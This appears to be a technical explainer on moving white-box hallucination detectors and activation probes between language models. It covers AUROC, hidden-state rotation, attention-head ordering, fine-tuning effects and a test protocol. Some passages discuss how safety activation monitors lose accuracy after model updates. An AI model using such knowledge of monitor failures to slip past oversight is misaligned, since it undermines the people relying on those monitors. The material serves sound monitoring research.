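# Moving white-box hallucination detectors between language models

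## What white-box detectors read and what it means to transfer one

A white-box hallucination detector estimates whether a language model's answer is wrong by examining the numbers the model computed while processing that answer. These models are transformers, networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and compute many intermediate values for each token. Researchers train small classifiers on these values. Checking an answer this way takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the values. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) reports that rival methods, which prompt a model repeatedly or consult another one, take up to several seconds per answer. However, the classifier expects inputs of one particular model's shape, so a developer who switches models has to find out whether the old detector is still useful.

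### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" has no settled definition. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that counted 31 frameworks for it, and uses the word for any error a model makes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it more narrowly, for "a plausible falsehood".

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" widened. In machine translation, it meant a translation unrelated to its source text. In summarisation, it likewise meant a passage the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. Once models were answering questions from memory, people also applied the word to fluent but false statements.

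Detection research uses both meanings. In a closed-book setting, the model gets a question and no documents, and researchers judge its answer against real-world facts. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. When the prompt supplies a document, researchers judge the output against that document. If an article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations and the summary says it exceeded them, the summary is a hallucination, whatever the company's actual results were. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the first kind factuality errors and the second faithfulness errors. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses "contextual hallucination" for cases where the prompt contains the correct facts and the output departs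 from them.

The two standards can disagree about a single sentence. Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. The reply is wrong according to the document but correct about the world. Liu and colleagues therefore make the standard an explicit part of the definition. They split an output *y* into its atomic claims *C(y)* and fix a reference world *W* and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources. The output hallucinates if at least one claim in *C(y)* is false under *W* and *P*. A claim that nobody can evaluate counts as unknown and does not make the output a hallucination.

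In practice, labelling is less uniform. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) counts a name or date as hallucinated when its annotator finds too little information to judge it. Papers also differ in how they treat refusals. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, leaves abstentions out of the data, whereas *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) labels an explicit "I do not know" as truthful. Anyone comparing a detector's scores on two models should check that both sets of labels follow the same rules, because the scores for a model that refuses often will depend on how refusals are labelled.

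### What one answer leaves behind

Suppose we ask Llama-2-7B "What is the capital of Connecticut?", an example question from Orgad and colleagues, and it answers "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". The model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. For simplicity, we count each word and the question mark as one token, though real tokenisers split text less neatly. The question then has seven tokens and the answer six.

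The model first turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Every layer then updates that vector in two steps. First, attention heads working in parallel bring in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. Then a small feed-forward network transforms the result. Each step adds its output to the vector. The vector for token *t* after layer *l* is the hidden state *h*<sub>*l,t*</sub>. For the six answer tokens, the model computes 32 × 6 = 192 hidden states, or 786,432 numbers. Bar-Shalom and colleagues call the full stack (layers × tokens × width) an activation tensor. They estimate that for a model with 50 layers and the same width, the tensor for a 512-token response takes up about 0.2 gigabytes.

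Detectors can also read attention weights. When the model processes "Hartford", the thirteenth token, each attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the thirteen tokens so far. One head may put most of its weight on "Connecticut", and another on the word just before "Hartford". Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads across its layers, so this token yields 13,312 attention weights.

Token probabilities are computed from the last layer's hidden state. At "is", the model uses that state to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. "Hartford" might get 0.62 and "Bridgeport" 0.15 (invented values). The model emits one token, which becomes the next input, and the cycle repeats. In *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) record the probability of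 the emitted token and the probabilities of the *K* most likely candidates at each step, with *K* = 10 in most of their experiments.

| Record for the six-token answer | Numbers | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, all layers | 786,432 | White-box |
| Attention weights, all heads | 64,512 | White-box |
| Ten most likely candidates per step | 60 | Gray-box |
| Probability of each emitted token | 6 | Gray-box |
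| The text itself | none | Black-box |

The last column follows the usual division, which Li and colleagues adopt for the 16 detectors in their benchmark. Black-box detectors use only generated text. SelfCheckGPT, for example, samples further answers to the same question and looks for contradictions. Gray-box detectors use output probabilities, and white-box detectors use hidden states, attention maps or other internal values. The boundary is mostly commercial, since a company that sells a model through an interface may expose some token probabilities but keep the hidden states to itself, as was the case for GPT-4.1 when Goldshtein and colleagues tested their detector on it. Li and colleagues found that more access raises the best achievable performance but does not give robust gains everywhere.

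A model also computes all of these values for text that a person or another model wrote. As it reads the text, it produces hidden states and attention weights for every token, along with the probability it would have given each next token. One of the procedures people call transfer depends on this.

### From recorded values to a score

A probe is a small classifier trained on these internal values. The simplest is linear:

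*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is one hidden state, **w** is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training finds the **w** and *b* that best separate answers labelled correct from those labelled wrong. On Llama-2-7B, this means learning 4,097 values. Obeso and colleagues attach a probe of this form about 95% of the way through the model's layers and score each token as the model generates it.

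Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built one of the best-known probes, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). Its input is the hidden state of one layer at the final word of a statement. Its classifier is a nonlinear feed-forward network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, or about 1.1 million weights for a 4,096-wide model. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and always tested it on a topic left out of training. Half the sentences were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. SAPLMA averaged 71% on Facebook's older OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama-2-7B. Both models have 32 layers and the same width, but the best layer was the 20th in OPT and the 16th in Llama. Azaria and Mitchell expected the best layer to depend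 on the model.

Azaria and Mitchell tested whether their classifier, a network with a million weights, was just memorising its training sentences. When they shuffled the true and false labels at random and retrained it, accuracy on the training data fell from 86.4% to 62.5%. So the classifier could memorise a little, but most of its fit came from structure in the hidden states.

Chuang and colleagues' attention-based detector reduces each attention head to one number, the share of its attention that goes to the supplied context rather than to the newly generated text. A logistic regression takes the numbers from all heads as input, 1,024 values on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The detector targets contextual hallucinations, because the share is not meaningful without a supplied context.

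A probability score needs no training. The detector averages the probabilities of the emitted tokens, and a low average suggests an error. Multiplying them instead, which gives the probability of the whole sentence, works badly. Azaria and Mitchell report that OPT-6.7b assigned a probability of about 7 × 10<sup>−16</sup> to "H2O is water, which is essential for humans" and about 3 × 10<sup>−10</sup> to "Humans don't need water". The false sentence was about 400,000 times more probable, largely because it is shorter. Averaging removes the effect of length, but it can hide a single improbable token. If the six answer tokens in the Connecticut example had probabilities 0.90, 0.95, 0.99, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.40, the mean would be a high 0.87, although the only token that carries the answer is the one at 0.40. Some detectors use the minimum for this reason.

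### AUROC

All of these detectors output a score, and researchers usually measure how good the scores are with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of hallucinations a detector catches against the share of correct answers it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging an answer changes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Here is an invented example with five answers, where a higher score means a higher suspected risk of hallucination.

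| Question | Model's answer | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | Hallucinated | 0.9 |
| Capital of Connecticut | Hartford | Correct | 0.6 |
| Capital of Canada | Toronto | Hallucinated | 0.4 |
| Capital of Japan | Tokyo | Correct | 0.3 |
| Capital of France | Paris | Correct | 0.1 |

Two hallucinated and three correct answers make six pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. "Sydney" scores above all three correct answers. "Toronto" scores above "Tokyo" and "Paris" but below "Hartford". Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score correct answers above hallucinated ones.

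AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the table were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but a system that flags answers above 0.5 would flag none of them. SAPLMA had a milder form of this problem. On 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b, the probe on the 28th layer reached an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64% with the threshold at 0.5, because it scored too many sentences as true. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. A detector with a good AUROC may therefore still perform poorly at a threshold chosen earlier, perhaps on another model.

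Papers also differ on which class counts as positive. Li and colleagues treat hallucination as positive, while Deng and colleagues give truthful answers the label 1. Reversing both the label and the score does not change the AUROC.

Orgad and colleagues used this measure to compare very different detectors for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The mean logit over the answer scored 0.60. The minimum logit over only the tokens that hold the actual answer ("Hartford" in the example above) scored 0.75. A linear probe scored 0.71 on the last generated token and 0.85 on the answer token. The position at which a probe reads can therefore matter as much as the choice between probing and probabilities, and it also has to carry over when the model changes.

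### Three procedures under one name

Suppose a developer has trained a detector on the internals of model A and wants to check the answers of model B. "Cross-model transfer" can refer to any of three procedures.

**(a) Direct reuse.** The detector takes B's internal values as input, without any fitting on B. Deng and colleagues define the task as training a detector on labelled answers from several source models, along with each model's internals, then applying it to a model that was absent from training. Bakker and Louizos (2026) also reuse a detector directly in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They freeze a probe trained on one model and apply it to another, but the new model must first process a set of shared reference examples, which requires neither labels nor training.

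**(b) Reuse after fitting.** The old detector runs on the output of a new component fitted to B. The fitting can use labels, as when Bar-Shalom and colleagues train a new linear map on each new model's labelled answers and keep the rest of their detector frozen. Chuang and colleagues did without labels when they moved a detector from Llama-2-7B-Chat to the 13B version, which has 1,600 heads instead of 1,024. They fitted a linear regression that reconstructs the smaller model's attention features from the larger model's. They describe the transfer as "without retraining", which is true of the classifier, but the regression still has to be fitted, using features from both models on the same examples.

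**(c) Reading by an observer.** The detector stays on A, which processes the text that B wrote. The detector doesn't use B's internals, so B can be a closed model. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, call the reading model an observer. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) reports experiments of this kind under the heading "Cross-Model Transferability", even though the detector stays on the observer. If the developer later wants to replace A, they again face the problem of moving the detector, because the probe fits only A's hidden states.

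| Procedure | Internals the detector reads | What it needs from B | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reuse | B's | Internal values; sometimes an unlabelled pass over shared examples | Deng and colleagues; Bakker and Louizos |
| Reuse after fitting, with labels | B's | Internal values and labelled answers | Bar-Shalom and colleagues |
| Reuse after fitting, no labels | B's | Internal values on examples that A also processes | Chuang and colleagues |
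| Reading by an observer | A's | Text only | Rathmayr and colleagues |

The published results seem contradictory because they test different procedures. Deng and colleagues write that detectors trained on one model typically fail on an unseen one, while Obeso and colleagues write that probes trained on one model reliably detect hallucinations in other models' outputs. Both can be right, because the failures come from feeding B's hidden states into A's probe and the successes come from having A read B's text. The common label "zero-shot" means only that nobody used labelled answers from the target model. It covers both direct reuse and fitting without labels, so it does not identify which procedure was used.

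Obeso and colleagues also take responses that one model wrote and an annotator labelled, run them through a second model, and train a new probe on that model. This resembles transfer, but it reuses the annotations, which are expensive to produce, rather than the detector.

### Size, family and dataset

Claims of transfer also differ in how dissimilar the two models are. Models of different sizes within a family, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat, differ in width and in the number of layers and heads, but share a design and most of their training recipe. Models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, usually also differ in tokeniser and training data. Deng and colleagues test transfer across families by training on models from two of three families and evaluating on the third. An average over many pairs of models can hide the difference between transfer within a family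 and transfer across families if most of the pairs come from the same family.

Changing the dataset is different from changing the model, and it can make a detector fail even on the model it was built for. Goldshtein and colleagues test the two changes separately, moving their detector between models on the same dataset and then between two question sets on the same model. Bakker and Louizos also change both at once, which is closer to what a developer faces when adopting a new model for a new use.

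Even when the questions are identical, moving a detector to model B changes its data, because B writes its own answers, gets different questions wrong, and errs at a different rate. Rathmayr and colleagues cite results from RAGTruth, a benchmark of responses written from supplied passages, in which the rate of unsupported content is 9.3% for GPT-4 and more than 50% for weaker models. Moving a detector between two such models changes the mix of right and wrong answers it receives, even if its inputs keep the same shape.

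## Why a detector fitted to one model fails on another

A trained detector refers to the source model's internals by index. A probe has one weight for each number in a hidden state, matched by position, and it reads the layer and token that its designer fixed. Detectors that use attention weights index the heads in the same way. If the target model has nothing at one of these indices, the software stops with an error. If the target has something there that plays a different role, the detector runs and returns scores that look ordinary but mean nothing. This is worse for a developer, who will not notice the fault until somebody compares the scores with labelled answers.

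The table compares Llama-2-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from another family.

| Quantity | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | If the sizes differ | If the sizes match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 4,096 | 3,584 | Error | Runs, but the coordinates do not correspond |
| Depth | 32 layers | 28 layers | Error if the chosen layer is missing; otherwise runs on a layer that may suit the task badly | Runs, with the same risk |
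| Attention heads | 1,024 | 784 | Error | Runs, but the heads do not correspond |
| Vocabulary | 32,000 tokens | About 152,000 tokens | Error if the detector reads a score for every token | Runs, but the entries may stand for different tokens |

### Width

A linear probe with 4,096 weights can't process a state with 3,584 numbers. Such differences are common even among small models. The six models Bakker and Louizos used in their trivia tests range in width from 2,048 to 4,096.

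Deng and colleagues stretch every hidden state to a common width *d*\* by inserting zeros. They move coordinate *k* of a model with width *d* to position ⌊(*k* − 1)*d*\*/*d*⌋ + 1 and put zeros everywhere else. With *d* = 2 and *d*\* = 4, for example, the state (5, 7) becomes (5, 0, 7, 0). This removes the error caused by mismatched widths, but it doesn't make position 3 mean the same thing in two models.

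### The arbitrary basis of hidden states

A detector can also fail to transfer between models of equal width. Suppose a model of width two produces the hidden state (1, 0) for every truthful answer and (−1, 0) for every false one. A probe with weights (1, 0) and no constant term returns the first coordinate. Truthful answers therefore score 1 and false ones −1, so the AUROC is 1 if higher scores mean "truthful".

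Rotating the whole space by 90 degrees moves truthful answers to (0, 1) and false ones to (0, −1). The two groups are as far apart as before, and a new probe with weights (0, 1) would separate them perfectly. The old probe gives both groups a score of 0, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. After a rotation of 180 degrees, truthful answers are at (−1, 0) and false ones at (1, 0), so the old probe ranks every false answer above every truthful one.

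Real hidden states are scattered around their averages, which we can model by adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. After a rotation by an angle θ, the average scores are cos θ for truthful answers and −cos θ for false ones, so the AUROC is Φ(√2 cos θ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Rotation | Average truthful state | Average score, truthful and false | AUROC without noise | AUROC with noise |
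|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 1 and −1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 30° | (0.87, 0.50) | 0.87 and −0.87 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 60° | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.50 and −0.50 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 90° | (0, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 180° | (−1, 0) | −1 and 1 | 0 | 0.08 |

A small rotation costs the old probe little, and a large one ruins it.

A model's behaviour doesn't determine how its hidden-state space is oriented. Suppose a layer computes **u** from *A***h**, where **h** is the hidden state and *A* is a matrix, and then adds *B***u** to **h**. Let *Q* be a rotation, so that *Q*<sup>T</sup>*Q* is the identity. Replace **h** with *Q***h**, *A* with *AQ*<sup>T</sup> and *B* with *QB*. The layer now computes **u** from *AQ*<sup>T</sup>*Q***h** = *A***h**, as before, and its new state is *Q*(**h** + *B***u**), the old one rotated. If we make the same change in every layer and at the final step that computes the logits,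 the model assigns the same probability to every token. (Llama-style models also rescale each hidden state by its length, which a rotation preserves, and by a fixed factor per coordinate, which the next matrix can absorb.) The original and rotated models produce identical text, but a probe that works on one can fail on the other.

The same rotation has to apply at every layer, because each layer adds its output to the state it received. Bar-Shalom and colleagues rely on a similar argument when they fit one linear map per model and use it at all layers and tokens.

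Two separately trained models start from different random weights, so we have little reason to expect their orientations to match. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically around 1/√4,096, or 1/64. With the same noise as in the table, a probe pointing in a random direction would have an AUROC of about 0.51 or 0.49. We should therefore expect a probe reused directly on another model to score near chance.

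### Layers and token positions

A probe that reads layer 30 can't run on a model with 28 layers. The usual remedy is to match relative depth, which Bakker and Louizos define as *l*/(*L* − 1) for layer *l* of a model with *L* layers, numbered from 0. A relative depth of 0.8 is then roughly layer 25 in a 32-layer model and layer 22 in a 28-layer one. This always gives the probe a layer to read, but it assumes that models perform similar computations at the same relative depth. Azaria and Mitchell's results cast doubt on this assumption, since SAPLMA worked best at different layers in two 32-layer models.

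Bar-Shalom and colleagues mapped the signal in more detail by training a separate logistic regression for every layer of Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at each of six token positions, the first three and last three of the answer. They plotted the AUROC of each combination as a heatmap. On Movies, a set of questions about which actor played a role, the signal was strongest in the middle layers of Llama and Mistral and in the final layers of Qwen. The best position in Mistral was layer 14 at the first answer token. The layer at the same relative depth in Qwen, about 0.45, is layer 12, which is far from where Qwen's signal peaks. Matching layers by relative depth would have worked tolerably between Llama and Mistral but not between Mistral and Qwen.

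Probing Llama and Qwen at Mistral's best position, rather than their own, lowered AUROC by about 0.07 on each. These probes were trained afresh on each model, so the loss comes entirely from reading the wrong position and not from mismatched coordinates. The token seems to matter more than the layer here. In the main results of Bar-Shalom and colleagues, a probe on the first answer token scored 0.758 on Llama and 0.867 on Qwen for the same dataset, while one on the last token scored 0.836 and 0.932. Those gaps are about as large as the whole loss. On Mistral, the first token was slightly better, at 0.756 against 0.749.

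The best token also changes with the task, so a developer can't rely on one position for each model. On IMDB, where the models judge whether a film review is positive, Llama's first answer token gave 0.936 and its last gave 0.805, the reverse of its pattern on Movies. For Qwen, the last token was still better, at 0.938 against 0.818.

For a newly trained probe, a poor choice of layer is usually less damaging than mismatched coordinates. Bakker and Louizos trained probes at a relative depth of 0.8 on all six models in their trivia tests, which averaged 0.966 on the models they were trained on. Probes moved between models can be much more sensitive to the choice of layer. In one of their safety tests, a version of their method that describes each state by its distances to shared examples transferred with an AUROC of 0.895 at a relative depth of 0.85, but only 0.775 at 0.80 and 0.746 at 0.90.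 They could identify the good depth only by using labels from the target model, which developers reuse detectors to avoid collecting.

### The number and order of attention heads

The rotation described above does not change attention weights, because a head computes them from *A***h**, which stays the same when the hidden state and the matrix rotate together. The problem for a detector that reads attention weights is instead that heads have no natural order.

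If the two models have different numbers of heads, the detector can't run, just as it can't with different widths. A logistic regression with 1,024 inputs can't accept 784. If the numbers are equal, the detector runs, but heads in the same position may do different things in the two models, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. An attention layer multiplies each head's output by that head's own matrix and adds the results, so swapping two heads together with their matrices leaves the layer's output unchanged. The 32 heads in one layer of Llama-2-7B could be in any of about 2.6 × 10<sup>35</sup> orders without affecting the text.

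Reordering attention heads affects a classifier with one weight per head in the same way as a rotation. Suppose a model has two heads, and the detector's features are the shares of attention that each head gives to a supplied document, as in Chuang and colleagues' detector. If a supported answer has the features (0.8, 0.3) and a hallucinated one has (0.3, 0.8), a classifier with weights (1, −1) gives them scores of 0.5 and −0.5. Swapping the two heads reverses the ranking, because the supported answer now scores −0.5 and the hallucinated one 0.5.

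Swapping the heads can also leave the classifier unable to tell the answers apart. If the second head's share is 0.5 for both answers, the features are (0.8, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.5), and a classifier with weights (1, 0) separates them. After the swap, the features are (0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.3), so both answers score 0.5.

Separately trained models differ in more than the order of their heads. A head in one model may have no close counterpart in the other, in which case reordering the heads would only partly fix the mismatch.

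### Tokenisers and vocabularies

A different tokeniser changes what a hidden-state probe reads, although the probe can usually still run because every token has a hidden state. If one tokeniser keeps "Hartford" whole and another splits it into "Hart" and "ford", a probe on the first token of the split name reads a state computed before the model has processed "ford". Orgad and colleagues' results on Mistral show that changing which token a probe reads can matter even within one model. Reading the last token of the prompt avoids differences in how the answer is split, but that token may belong to a chat format that differs between models.

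Detectors that take the full list of logits as input depend on the model's vocabulary. Moving one from Llama-2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B would cause an error, because the lists have different lengths. Llama-2-7B and the first version of Mistral-7B both have 32,000 tokens, so a detector moved between them would run, but many entries in the two lists stand for different pieces of text. Matching the entries by their text would help only where both vocabularies contain the same piece.

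### Tests on models with matching shapes

Deng and colleagues tested whether probes transfer between models of the same shape, as they would if incompatible sizes were the main obstacle. They used Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-8B, which have the same width and so need no padding. They drew up to 1,000 examples from each of seven benchmarks covering question answering, conversation, mathematics, programming and tool use. For each model, they trained on 20% of the examples and tested on the rest.

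One study compared three detectors that read hidden states: SAPLMA, MM and SEP. MM scores a state by its position along the direction from the average false state to the average true one. SEP is a linear probe trained to predict how much the meaning of a model's answer varies over repeated attempts. All three detectors did well on the model they were trained on but fell close to chance on the other two models.

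Training on more models didn't help. Deng and colleagues also tested these detectors across model families, with eight target models in all, padding the hidden states where widths differed. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, MM, SEP and SAPLMA scored between about 0.50 and 0.52 on every target, and LapEigvals, which uses attention maps, also stayed near chance. Perplexity, which is computed from token probabilities and needs no training, averaged about 0.65. A developer moving to a model from another family would do better to discard the old probe than to reuse it.

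To check whether the detectors were poor at handling anything unfamiliar, Deng and colleagues kept the model fixed, trained them on six benchmarks and tested them on the seventh. The detectors that had been near chance on new models scored between 0.64 and 0.68. Their weakness on new models seems to come largely from the change of model, but the comparison doesn't prove this because, as Deng and colleagues note, the training data also differed between the two experiments.

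Bakker and Louizos ran a cleaner test, moving ordinary linear probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both models have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and every probe read layer 25. On multiple-choice trivia, one set of probes predicted which option the model would choose, and another predicted which option was correct. Across both tasks and both directions, the transferred probes averaged 0.480, compared with 0.966 for probes tested on the model they were trained on.

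The probes that predicted the correct option are the most informative, because the questions, options and labels are the same for both models. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, each model writes its own answers, so changing the model also changes the text and the labels. Those changes can't explain the results for the correct-option probes, which still averaged only 0.44 after transfer. On a separate safety task, where probes predicted whether another model would label a response unsafe, the average over both directions and two datasets was 0.497. Both models contained the information, since a probe trained on distances to shared examples averaged 0.94 when transferred between them on the trivia tasks.

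Scores varied widely around these averages. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the probe for the correct option scored 0.196 when it moved from Llama to Mistral. With about 200 test questions, random scores would usually fall within a few hundredths of 0.5, so this is a real reversal of the ranking, as in the 180-degree example. The probe for the chosen option scored 0.695 on the same dataset in the same direction. This is weak evidence of partial success, because the standard error over three runs was 0.172, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.30. The runs differed only in how the data were split and how the probes were trained.

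Such wide swings wouldn't occur if the probes pointed in random directions and the hidden states varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions. Hidden states probably vary mostly along far fewer directions, which makes a strong accidental match or mismatch more likely. A single run that transfers at 0.7 is therefore weak evidence, because the match may be accidental. Reversing the scores would fix the SciQ result, but the developer would need labelled answers to know that the scores needed reversing.

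Another measurement by Deng and colleagues suggests that separately trained models differ by more than a rotation, so a single rotation may not repair every probe. They took 5,000 examples, found the ten nearest neighbours of each one within each model's own hidden states, and counted how many neighbours two models had in common. A rotation preserves the similarities between states, so two models that differed only by a rotation would share all ten. Across five pairs of models, the overlap was between 3% and 11%. Chance would give about 0.2%, so the models do organise examples in partly similar ways. Some of the difference arises because the models wrote different answers. A small neural network trained on the same raw states scored between 0.47 and 0.52 when transferred between these pairs, so using a nonlinear classifier doesn't avoid the problem.

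### Fine-tuned versions of one model

A fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights instead of random ones, so its hidden states should stay close to the original coordinates. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this by training linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, freezing them, and running them on updated versions of the same models. The probes covered four safety tasks, such as detecting harmful requests or personal information, and each read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers. He made 2,520 comparisons of a probe's AUROC before and after an update.

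Some of the updates quantised the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small correction to the original weights without changing them. QLoRA trains such a correction on a quantised model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost 0.05 or more | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
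|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three types) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | None |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 13.75% |

Fine-tuned models thus largely keep their coordinates, in that a typical probe loses a few hundredths rather than falling to chance. But about one probe in seven became unusable by Duan's standard, and nearly half lost enough to matter. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector still works just because the model has the same name and shape.

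New probes that Duan trained on the updated models regained a median of 98% of the performance the old ones had lost. He also ran the same unlabelled prompts through the original and updated models and fitted a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones. With this map, the frozen probes recovered in all 111 cases that needed repair. A probe counted as recovered if it regained half its loss or exceeded 0.70, which is a fairly lenient test, but typical results were better. Probes for personal information, for example, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, against 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of prompts failed, so the correct pairing mattered. The updates had apparently shifted the relevant directions without erasing the information, much like the smaller rotations in the two-dimensional example.

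How much a probe loses depends heavily on what it detects. Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost 0.05 or more, compared with 8% of those that separated unsafe prompts from harmless ones that sound unsafe. Duan could partly predict the losses from facts known before the update, such as the probe's layer and original AUROC. When he left a type of update out of the data used to fit his predictor, its predictions for that type had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. When he left out a model instead, the advantage was small, at 0.67 against 0.64. Such predictions can help a developer decide which probes to check first, but the developer still needs to check them all.

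Bakker and Louizos ran a similar experiment, with less reassuring results for the task that Duan found most stable. They used the same collection of unsafe and harmless prompts and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Standard probes lost 0.08 to 0.10 on the smaller model and 0.05 to 0.08 on the larger one. Quantisation had almost no effect on probes for the larger model but lowered results on the smaller one by 0.02 to 0.04, mostly at a single layer. The two papers used different fine-tuning data, and Bakker and Louizos report averages over layers where Duan reports medians, so a few badly affected layers would affect their figures more. Whatever explains the difference, the stability of one kind of probe under one update is a poor guide to its stability under another.

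Neither experiment included a hallucination probe. Duan's main results may understate the risk for one, because his probes read the prompt and hallucination probes usually read the response. In a small check of 12 cases, probes that read the response lost 0.082 after an update, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

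## How to test whether a detector has transferred

A detector with an AUROC of 0.78 on a new model may have lost almost no performance in the move, or it may do worse than averaging the model's token probabilities. To tell which, a tester needs to compare it, on the same answers, with a detector trained on the new model and with the best method that needs no training.

### A test protocol

1. Sort the available models into families, hold out at least one whole family, and train the detector on the rest.
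2. Let the target model write its own answers to questions that appear nowhere in the training data. Label them by the rule used for the source models.
3. Freeze the detector before looking at the target's labels. This covers the layer, the token position, the scaling of the inputs, the direction of the score and the threshold, as well as the weights.
4. Run the frozen detector on the target's internals. Record its AUROC, and its recall and false positive rate at the frozen threshold.
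5. Train a detector of the same kind on other labelled answers from the target, and score it on the same test answers. This is the upper reference.
6. Score those answers with training-free baselines, such as the mean and minimum token probability. The best of them is the lower reference.
7. Repeat with other targets and random seeds, and report every target separately.

Holding out one model is a weaker test than holding out its whole family. Bakker and Louizos used six models for their trivia and safety tests, including three from the Qwen family and two from Llama. When they held out Qwen2.5-7B, the sources still included two other Qwen models. They therefore added three targets from outside these families. On Toxic-chat, a set of real user conversations, their safety probes averaged 0.836 on the original six models. They scored 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B, 0.726 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 on GPT-OSS-20B.

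One held-out family may not be enough either. Bakker and Louizos tested transfer on mathematics with four models from four families, so each held-out model came from a family the probe had not seen. Transfer worked well on average, but the same probes scored only 0.524 on a fifth model, GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached nearly 0.79, so the model's internals did contain a usable signal. Without this second score, a tester could not distinguish a failed transfer from a model with no usable signal.

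The second step matters because some tests don't check whether the target was wrong. For example, a high score for Bakker and Louizos's correct-option probes doesn't show that the probes can detect when the target chose the wrong option. Their mathematics test is closer to hallucination detection because each model writes its own solution, and after 128 tokens the probe predicts whether the finished solution will be correct.

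Target labels can also leak in when the tester chooses among probes from several source models, because picking the one that does best on the target uses the target's labels. Bakker and Louizos instead tested each probe on the other source models and applied the best one to the target. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, this gave a transferred AUROC of 0.780, compared with an average of 0.752 over all sources.

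### The retained share

On MATH-500, Bakker and Louizos's probes, which read an answer's distances to shared examples, scored 0.818 on the model they were trained on. Out of 100 pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, such a probe orders 81.8 correctly and 18.2 wrongly, a net of 63.6. The transferred probe's net is 78.0 − 22.0 = 56.0, and random scores have a net of zero. The retained share is the ratio of the two nets, which simplifies to the AUROCs' distances from chance:

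retained share = (0.780 − 0.5) / (0.818 − 0.5) = 0.280 / 0.318 = 88%

Dividing the raw AUROCs gives 95%, which is too flattering, since by that measure random scores would "retain" 61%.

The retained share depends on which scores go into the formula. It is 100% when the reference is an ordinary probe trained directly on each target's hidden states, which scored 0.779 on MATH-500. It is 79% when the average over all sources replaces the score from the selected source. The 88% figure shows how much this kind of detector retains when the model changes, but the 100% figure is more useful to a developer deciding whether to label answers and train an ordinary probe. On GPT-OSS-20B, the share was only about 8%.

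The ratio also becomes unstable when the same-model score is close to chance. If a detector scores 0.55 on its own model and 0.54 after transfer, it retains 80% of a margin of only 0.05 above chance. An error of 0.02 in the transfer score would change the ratio to 40% or 120%.

### Comparing with a training-free baseline

A detector can retain most of its performance and still not be worth using, as in the first of these invented cases.

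| Score on the target's answers | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same-model detector | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Transferred detector | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Mean token probability | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Retained share | 91% | 75% |
| Better choice without target labels | Mean token probability | Transferred detector |

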